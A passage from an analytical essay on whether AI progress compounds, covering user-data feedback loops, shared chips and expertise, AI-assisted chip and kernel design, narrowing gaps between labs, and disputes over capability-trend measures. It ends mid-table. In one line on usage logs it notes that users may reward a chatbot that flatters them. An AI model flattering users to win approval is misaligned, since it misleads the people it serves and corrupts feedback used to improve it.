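A company can have a secure lead without its progress compounding. Klein and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper for the firm that has more of it. In the model, one firm comes to dominate the market, and innovation then slows. Challengers hold back because the leader could copy any improvement quickly and at lower cost, and the leader has little reason to improve its product while nobody threatens it.

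### Training on use and on graded tasks

A coding assistant's logs can record whether a programmer kept, rewrote or deleted a suggestion, and whether the finished code passed its tests. An AI developer can use the successful cases as examples for a model to imitate, or turn the outcomes into rewards for reinforcement learning. Ordinary chatbot conversations are harder to grade, because a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

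AI developers also create graded tasks that don't depend on customers. Farboodi and colleagues cite press reports of virtual workplaces with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser, where a model can practise office work. They also cite a report that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their daily work on their own devices. The aim is to capture know-how that people learn on the job and rarely write down.

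Training on graded tasks can work very well. The small Qwen model, for example, improved a lot by practising logic problems. But new users don't automatically supply more of these tasks, so progress that relies on them is input-driven unless the product's revenue pays for the tasks or AI systems do most of the writing and checking.

Product use can still make this spending more effective. Developers can use logs to see where an agent fails, then build tasks for the failures that matter most to customers. But logs become harder to interpret as agents take on longer jobs. If an agent takes 300 steps to prepare a set of accounts and the total is wrong, the developer doesn't know at which step it went wrong.

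### Better data or better algorithms

Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms comes from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) counts both better data and better algorithms as software progress, and says the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer. Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency can thus include the effects of better choices of training data.

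The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), where he sees few truly algorithmic changes with a massive impact in the preceding three years or so. The main ones he lists are reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. Both depend heavily on the right datasets. He considers the effect of most other changes, such as better optimisers, tiny compared with that of better data.

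*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale test of this idea. The test compared improvements in model design, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with improvements in open datasets. The oldest dataset, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. The results seem to imply that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data engineering, though the essay calls this interpretation naive.

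Experiments with small models can miss much of what better algorithms contribute at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, and that these account for most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade. Most of the innovations the researchers tested gave small savings that didn't grow with scale.

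Even if Millidge is right, his argument offers little support for the loop from users to better products. The datasets in the small-scale test came from the public web, not from a product's customers. Much of their advantage came from the method for choosing which pages to keep. A laboratory can apply that method to every product it makes, and so can its rivals once the method is public.

### The data loop across an economy

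Farboodi and colleagues extend the loop from one company to a whole economy. In their model, either workers or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Doing a task produces data, which makes machines better at that task and, where the data transfers, at others. Firms then automate more tasks. Workers produce this data too, so they gradually help train the machines that replace them.

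Data from one task can help automate another indirectly. Driving data might do little for a humanoid in a kitchen but help a delivery robot, whose data helps a warehouse robot, whose data helps the humanoid. If chains like this connect every task to every other, firms in the model eventually automate everything, even if returns to data diminish quickly. Weak links can delay full automation for a long time. Firms may rapidly automate a core of closely related tasks, which keep generating data useful within that core, while most of the economy still relies on people.

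With a fixed stock of machines, automation eventually slows. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share halved between year 10 and year 20, it would halve again by year 40 and again by year 80.

Growth becomes explosive once firms can invest their output in more machines, even with steeply diminishing returns to data. Data makes both new and old machines more productive and lets them take over more tasks. This argument for compounding depends on investment as well as data. It also assumes that data never loses value, which is more plausible for a recording of someone folding a shirt than for a log of last year's searches.

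In Jones and Tonetti's model, which has no machines to invest in, data has a much smaller effect. In their numerical example, consumption per person grows by 0.67 percent a year if firms can't sell data to each other and by 0.79 percent if they share it widely. Sharing raises the growth rate only because the population grows by 2 percent a year, which increases the number of firms producing data. With a constant population, long-run growth would be zero in both cases, so the growth is input-driven.

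### Limits on sharing

Data from one product may be irrelevant to another. Most driving footage, for example, is probably irrelevant to controlling a robot's hand. Data can also become less relevant over time. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) models this loss of value as a change in the probability distribution that generates the data. If people's tastes shift, last year's data describes a distribution that no longer exists. The same approach can measure how well one user's data predicts another user's preferences.

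Privacy law can prevent reuse even when data is relevant. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. This could matter a great deal for household robots, which record the inside of people's homes. The EU's Digital Markets Act also limits how far the largest platforms can combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. But Klein and colleagues point out that the same law gives rival search engines a right to request search data from those platforms.

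Klein and colleagues favour such sharing because the original owner can keep using the data. But Hagiu and Wright argue that privacy restrictions and compulsory sharing can each unintentionally leave customers worse off overall.

Contracts also limit data sharing, because business customers often forbid a supplier to train on their code, documents or conversations. The lost volume may not matter much, for the same reason that the data loop is weak. With an exponent of 0.1, losing half the data raises the error by only 7 percent, and losing 90 percent raises it by 26 percent. But these figures assume that the missing data resembles the rest. If banks and hospitals refuse and small web companies agree, an assistant will have few examples of banking or medical work, much as Cliqz had few examples of rare searches.

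Companies may also refuse to share data they could legally sell. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard it for fear that competitors will use it to replace them, although wider use would make the industry more productive. In their model, when consumers own their data, they weigh the price against their privacy and sell it to many firms, and the outcome is nearly optimal.

Usage logs can also be misleading. People tend to click on the top search result first, whether or not it is the best. For some of the Yahoo searches, Schäfer and Sapi compared clicks with expert judgements. The correlation was 0.45 on one measure of those judgements and 0.55 on another, so clicks reflected quality only roughly. AI products face the same problem. Users may approve of a chatbot that flatters them, and a programmer may accept code that fails a month later. If all the logs share such a bias, collecting more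 of them won't remove it. The developer needs independent checks, such as tests or expert reviews, and often has to design them separately for each product.

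## Shared chips, software and expertise

A company can train a driving system and a chatbot on the same chips and have the same engineers work on both, even though driving footage is of little use in training a chatbot. AI also helps to design chips and speed up the code that runs on them, so some of the benefit goes back into AI development. Progress may compound if these gains are large enough, but one company's lead is less likely to compound if its rivals can easily get the same gains.

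### One chip design, many uses

Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known case of hardware reuse in AI. Drawing one frame of a game requires the same few calculations for millions of pixels, so GPUs have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which the same units can do. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its gaming chips for other work. Five years later, three researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars each to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the current boom. Gamers had in effect paid for the chips' development, and they have since benefited from the AI work, because Nvidia now uses neural networks to sharpen game images.

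Designing an advanced AI chip costs around half a billion dollars, according to industry sources cited in *Anthropic may develop its own AI chips* (Gülen, 2026). A company pays this once, however many chips it makes, so each additional product that uses the chip lowers the average cost per chip.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 million | $500 |
| 1.5 million | $333 |
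| 3.6 million | $139 |
| 10 million | $50 |

A carmaker that puts its own chip in a million cars and then in 500,000 robots saves $167 per machine. Nvidia would save only about $30 per chip by selling another million to robot makers. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100 and H200 chips by the end of 2024, at roughly $25,000 each, so the design cost per chip was already below 1 percent of the price. Sharing a design therefore saves the most per chip when a company makes few chips.

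Cars, robots and data centres also need different chips. An H100 can draw 700 watts, which is a heavy load for a battery-powered robot, so companies tend to reuse parts of a design and its software, not the whole chip. SiliconANGLE notes that an off-the-shelf chip might have slightly more or less memory than a language model requires, and that designing the chip and the model together removes the mismatch. OpenAI did this with its first chip, Jalapeño, but a closer fit to one job makes a chip less reusable for others. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the chip for running models, not for training them.

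Once a chip is running, using it for one product leaves less capacity for others. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, and The Information reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for its share. SpaceX could use those chips for its own models, but it would lose the rent. A company that moves chips from its chatbot to its robot gives up something of similar value, even if no money changes hands.

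Chips also age much faster than most methods do. Epoch AI estimates that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of all installed Nvidia computing power about four years after their introduction. A company has to keep buying chips to maintain its share of the total.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It based the estimate on company accounts and sales figures, converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of H100s. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the yearly growth factor.

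In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that growth in the capacity added each quarter had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. This doesn't conflict with the older figure, which covers the whole stock. But if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will fall towards the same rate.

Better chip designs explain only part of this. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 does about 3.2 times as much computing as its predecessor, the A100, but costs just over twice as much. A dollar therefore bought about 50 percent more computing after a generation of design work. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Most of that increase came from making more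 chips, and the rest from more powerful ones.

Capacity is thus growing largely because companies are spending more on it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. This spending is part of a financial feedback loop only to the extent that customers, rather than investors, pay for it.

Laboratories use much of this compute for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether the 10 percent estimate for OpenAI in 2024 also held at other companies. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their research spending to list their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training each company's released models and compared it with the company's research spending about three months earlier.

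| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and how much they cost per hour. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's total, and without it MiniMax's share would be close to OpenAI's.

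An experiment uses up chip time, but any number of teams can use its result. If a laboratory spends $10 million finding out that a training method fails, none of its product teams has to try that method again. Reusing results may be the most valuable form of hardware sharing, since only one team can use the chips at a time. The result can also leak, which would save a competitor the same $10 million.

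### AI that improves its own chips and code

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-documented example of AI improving the hardware and software it runs on. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an algorithm chooses which versions to develop further. The method suits chips and low-level code because a computer can test whether a change makes them faster and keeps their output correct.

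Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in its Gemini models by 23 percent. A kernel is a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The change cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. Engineers can speed up other kernels, but each has a similar limit. One such improvement every month would make training about 13 percent faster after a year.

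AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which Google Cloud says recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The gain comes from what VentureBeat describes as stranded resources, such as spare processor time on a machine that has run out of memory. Better scheduling can recover only this stranded capacity. For a company of Google's size, 0.7 percent is worth a great deal of money, but at the worldwide growth rates above, new chips add that much capacity every two or three days.

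Google's AlphaChip is an AI system that arranges components on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. It trains on blocks from previous generations before working on the current one, so what it learns from one chip carries over to the next. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU generation since 2020. A later system, AlphaEvolve, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Designers checked that the circuit still worked and put the change into an upcoming TPU.

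By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The post, published a year after the first announcement, still describes the chips with the redesigned circuit as "next-generation". Google can use a faster kernel almost at once, but it can't use a better circuit until the next chip has been made and installed in data centres. The loop through hardware is therefore much slower than the loop through software.

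Some of Google's customers report much larger gains than Google does. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software firm Schrödinger got a roughly fourfold speed-up in models that simulate molecules. Google chose which successes to publicise, but the difference is probably also due to its own engineers having tuned Gemini's code for years, which left fewer easy savings. A summary of Anthropic's safety document for *Claude Mythos Preview*, an April 2026 model, lists a 399-fold speed-up on a kernel-writing test. A speed-up that large requires very slow starting code, and nobody should expect it from code that experts have already optimised.

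OpenAI and Anthropic also use their models to design chips, but they have published fewer measurements. OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind, and says that its models sped up parts of the work. It doesn't say by how much, and Broadcom brought long experience of designing chips for other companies. OpenAI also says that the chip will run its most important workloads close to the hardware's theoretical limits. If so, better software could add little performance on that chip.

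Anthropic's evidence is weaker. Its 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, according to *AI: Anthropic & OpenAI Use AI to Design AI Chips* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on a report in The Information. The engineers found that Claude shortened the work, but only compared with their own estimates of how long Nvidia and AMD take. Anthropic was also making this case to investors ahead of its share sale. On a chip-design benchmark that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent. Newer models may do better, and Anthropic plans to build simulations in which Claude learns to test chip designs, but people still do most of the design work.

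AI could well make chip design much faster, but that would not necessarily make each chip better. If a company designs each chip in nine months instead of eighteen and every generation brings the same improvement, hardware improves twice as fast. The rate then stays constant unless each new generation of AI shortens the design work again. Even then, factories limit how short the whole cycle can get.

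### Methods, tools and people

Expertise is the broadest of the shared inputs. It includes methods such as the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017 as a way to translate text, and engineers have since used it to process images, sound and the movements of robots. Expertise also includes the tools a laboratory needs, such as simulators, test suites, programs that clean data, and software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips and restarts it when some of them fail. A team working on a new product can use all of these from the first day.

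The rest is what experienced staff know, such as which promising ideas failed, what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong, and which results from small experiments hold up in large models. Companies seldom write this knowledge down and publish even less of it. Staff can also apply it to other kinds of work. When OpenAI announced its chip programme, it said that designing its own chips would let it build what it had learned from developing models and products into the hardware (OpenAI, 2025).

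Better tools raise *d* in Jones's equation, so they speed up progress only for a while, like the shared simulator discussed earlier. A team that adapts a car's software for a robot also learns something, but it's much less clear that what it learns makes the next training method easier to find.

### What shared inputs were worth to manufacturers

Koh and Raval's study, discussed earlier, is one of the few to measure shared inputs directly, because most company data doesn't show which inputs serve several products. The study uses data the US Federal Trade Commission collected from 1974 to 1977. Each year, the Commission required between 436 and 469 large manufacturers to report separately on each line of business and to say which assets and expenses they could not assign to any one line. These firms averaged about ten lines each and accounted for about half of American manufacturing revenue.

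Koh and Raval then estimated how much a line's revenue depends on its private inputs, *P*, and on the inputs it shares with the rest of the firm, *S*. In simplified form, their equation is

outputʳ = 0.958 × *P*ʳ + 0.042 × *S*ʳ

The exponent *r*, about 0.62, describes how easily shared and private inputs can replace each other. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2.6, and any elasticity above 1 means that the two are substitutes. If a line starts with one unit of each, halving the shared inputs lowers output by about 2 percent, whereas halving the private inputs lowers it by 48 percent. Removing the shared inputs entirely would lower output by only about 7 percent.

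Shared inputs look more valuable across a whole firm, because they raise revenue in every product line at once. For the median firm, 1 percent more shared management and marketing raised total revenue by 0.11 percent, and 1 percent more shared capital raised it by 0.08 percent. The same increases in private inputs raised revenue more, by 0.21 percent for management and marketing and 0.12 percent for capital.

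The survey's shared inputs were capital, management and marketing, so the estimates largely miss shared research. A foundation model probably matters far more to a chatbot or a robot than a shared head office did to a maker of glass bottles, so the weight on *S* could be much higher than 0.042 in AI. The two kinds of input might also be complements, with an elasticity below 1, in which case a product with no shared inputs would produce nothing. A language model with no pre-training comes close to this case. But a single-product rival can get a pre-trained model by downloading an open one or renting access to a closed one.

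The study also found that about 76 percent of the differences in productivity were between product lines within the same firm, not between firms. Larger firms tended to be especially productive in their main products and less so in marginal ones, and the gap widened as they added more products. If AI companies are similar, a carmaker's strength in cars is a poor predictor of how well it will do if it expands into robots.

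### Who captures the gains

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why reuse might lead to a market with only a few AI companies. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. The company with the most customers can therefore spread the training cost over more of them (economies of scale), and it can adapt the same model to many uses (economies of scope). They see a risk that the market will tip, where an early lead attracts so many users and so much money that rivals can't catch up. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as chips, models and applications.

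At the time, however, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

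When competition is that strong, customers get most of the benefit from reuse. This could weaken the loop that OpenAI describes around its new chip, in which better infrastructure leads to better models, then to more customers and revenue, and then to more investment in infrastructure. If OpenAI's computing costs fall by 10 percent and its rivals' costs fall too, they may all have to cut prices by a similar amount. They would then not keep the saving as profit, although lower prices could still bring in more customers.

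Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, still expect a concentrated market. They think companies can keep rivals out by controlling what is needed to use a good idea, including computing infrastructure, private data and user feedback, while patents and secrecy are unlikely to work for long. On this view, rivals will copy an AI company's expertise but struggle to match its data centres. So far, companies with money have been able to rent what they lack. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so when AlphaEvolve improves a Google chip, one of Google's strongest competitors may benefit too.

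### The narrowing gap between leading models

If reuse made each company's own progress compound, the leader's advantage should grow over time. Suppose two companies start at the same level, and one's technology improves threefold a year while the other's improves twofold. The first company's technology would be 1.5 times as advanced as the second's after one year, 2.25 times after two and 3.4 times after three.

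The public rankings moved in the opposite direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Among the top models of the four leading companies, the gap between first and fourth narrowed from about 97 points in the previous year's report to 22 points in March 2026. At those scores, the first model's expected win rate against the fourth fell from about 64 percent to about 53 percent.

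| Company | Arena score, March 2026 | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 0 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 |

The ranking also doesn't fit well with the idea that more products mean a bigger lead. Anthropic sold mostly language models and had not yet set up its chip team. Google has its own chips, a search engine and robot models, and Meta has its own chips and some of the world's largest social networks. The companies differ in too many other ways for the ranking to settle the question, but a broad range of products was clearly not enough to put Meta ahead, and Anthropic did not need one to get ahead.

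Arena scores are an imperfect measure of ability because voters may not notice which of two good answers is better, especially on hard technical questions. Models' scores could therefore get closer while their real abilities move further apart. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can improve their ranking by adapting models to the site. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, shrank from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, but grew again to 49 by March 2026.

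Staff carry much of the knowledge that moves between AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Amir Salek, a founder of Google's chip programme, according to Autobound (2026). Published research also spreads ideas. Google researchers invented the transformer, on which language models depend, but Korinek and Vipra point out that the rise of those models caught Google's own laboratories off guard.

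Open-weight models give other developers the finished model as well as the idea behind it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a personal computer gain the abilities of leading models in less than a year. Companies can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Even a rumour can help, because a laboratory that knows something is possible can stop testing the alternatives.

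Companies that can copy should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Copying explains how followers stay close better than it explains how several companies reach the front together, because a distilled model needs a stronger one to learn from. The leaders may be level partly because they buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of people and have all raised very large sums. These similarities would keep the gap between them narrow even if they learned nothing from each other.

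### Models the public cannot use

A defender of firm-specific compounding can reply that the rankings leave out the best models. In April 2026, weeks after the Arena scores above, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic at first withheld the model from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. A laboratory could in principle use such a model in its own research for months while its public products looked no better than its competitors'.

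But secrecy hides a growing lead only if the leader holds back more than its rivals do. If every company releases its models six months late, the public ranking is six months old. A lead that compounds should also show up in later releases. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Whatever advantage Mythos gave Anthropic in April, it hadn't left OpenAI far behind seven months later. That is a short time, though, and weak compounding could easily go unnoticed.

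Companies can also try to keep the most useful abilities to themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic doesn't want its rivals to use Claude Fable 5 for work that could help them train leading models. Anthropic says that when the model's safeguards detect such a request, a less capable Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's own researchers don't face this restriction. If these barriers work, a company could sell its models to everyone and still be the only one to use them fully for AI research. That would make its lead harder to copy than one based on published methods, if the models speed up research enough to matter.

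## Whether AI capability is rising faster

AI companies learn from each other, so the whole industry could be speeding up even if no company is pulling away from its rivals. Most attempts to measure this use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This doesn't establish that progress compounds, because a chart can bend upwards due to the scale on its axis, and progress can speed up because companies put more resources into it.

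### What a straight line means

If the ECI rises in a straight line, the odds of success on a given benchmark multiply by the same factor every year. Suppose the ECI rises 14 points a year, and each 14-point rise multiplies the odds by ten. A model that scores 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1. The next year's model has odds of 10 to 1 and scores 91 percent, and the one after that has odds of 100 to 1 and scores 99 percent. The benchmark score rises by 41 percentage points and then by 8, which looks like a slowdown even though the ECI rises by the same amount both times.

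Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, for example from one hour to two, four and eight. Progress accelerates on this scale only if the doublings come closer together.

Whether AI capability appears to be rising faster depends heavily on the choice of scale. The table below uses Epoch AI's ECI scores and METR's (2026) time horizon estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

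| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (32 months) | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (10 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | +5.3 | +6.7 |
| Time horizon in doublings | +6.5 | +1.2 |
| ECI points | +23.8 | +5.0 |

Those ten weeks brought more progress than the previous 32 months when measured in hours, but about a fifth as much on the other two scales.

Epoch AI and METR don't claim that equal steps on their scales represent equal gains in ability, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has this property. The size of an ECI point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, and other curves could fit the scores just as well. Lewis also points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. A change in benchmark design could make the ECI and time horizon trends bend at the same time, so their agreement is weaker evidence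 than it seems.

Some of the rapid growth in AI time horizons between 2023 and 2025 may come from the tasks used to measure them rather than from faster improvement in the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long METR's tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour.

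Rankings don't depend on the scale, and they show that reasoning models moved clearly ahead. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last big model without reasoning, scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025, while the company's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. It is harder to say how much faster reasoning models have improved since, because almost all of their improvement has been above the highest score that models without reasoning ever reached.

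### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and two indexes they built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
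|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines, for models with and without reasoning | Can jump and change once |
| A line with at most one bend | Can change once, at whatever date fits best |
| A line with an added logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
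| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months and recorded the errors. Then they added one more model and repeated the process. They prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

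Separate lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This pattern is a one-time shift to a faster, constant pace, which would not be self-sustaining acceleration on these scales. However, several of the curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well, so the test can't rule out continued acceleration.

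WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The date of the change is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October. April was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. With so few record-setting models, an error of several months would not be surprising.

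### The trend since then

The ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The ECI doesn't show progress accelerating within this period. The record rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 a year, and by 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 a year.

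No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. By that point the trend line had reached 164.5, but the shortfall was well within the range Epoch AI expected.

Estimates based on the time horizon are less stable. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the doubling time.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
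|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but switching to the new set also clearly steepened the trend since 2023, because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models.

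METR also has too few long tasks to measure newer models precisely. It fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate at each task length and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length falls where there are few tasks or none. This is why the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take.

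These problems affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

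METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in November 2026. Model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026). METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and considered none of the results useful.

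Progress on real work may also be slower than ECI scores suggest. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from those scores with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

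Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, and its growth has accelerated. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the combined growth rate can rise even if each company's rate stays the same. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

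### What went into the progress

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, so most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending.

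Algorithmic efficiency has also grown quickly, but the exact rate is unknown. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter collects the main estimates. Ho and colleagues put the gain at 3-fold a year in 2024 and 6-fold in 2025, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3-fold and Scher 16-fold. The uncertainty ranges run from 1.5-fold to 200-fold. The newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

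One common method is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Few models are close enough in capability to compare, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain every year.

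Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the old methods. The last column below gives the share of effective compute's growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, that comes from training compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
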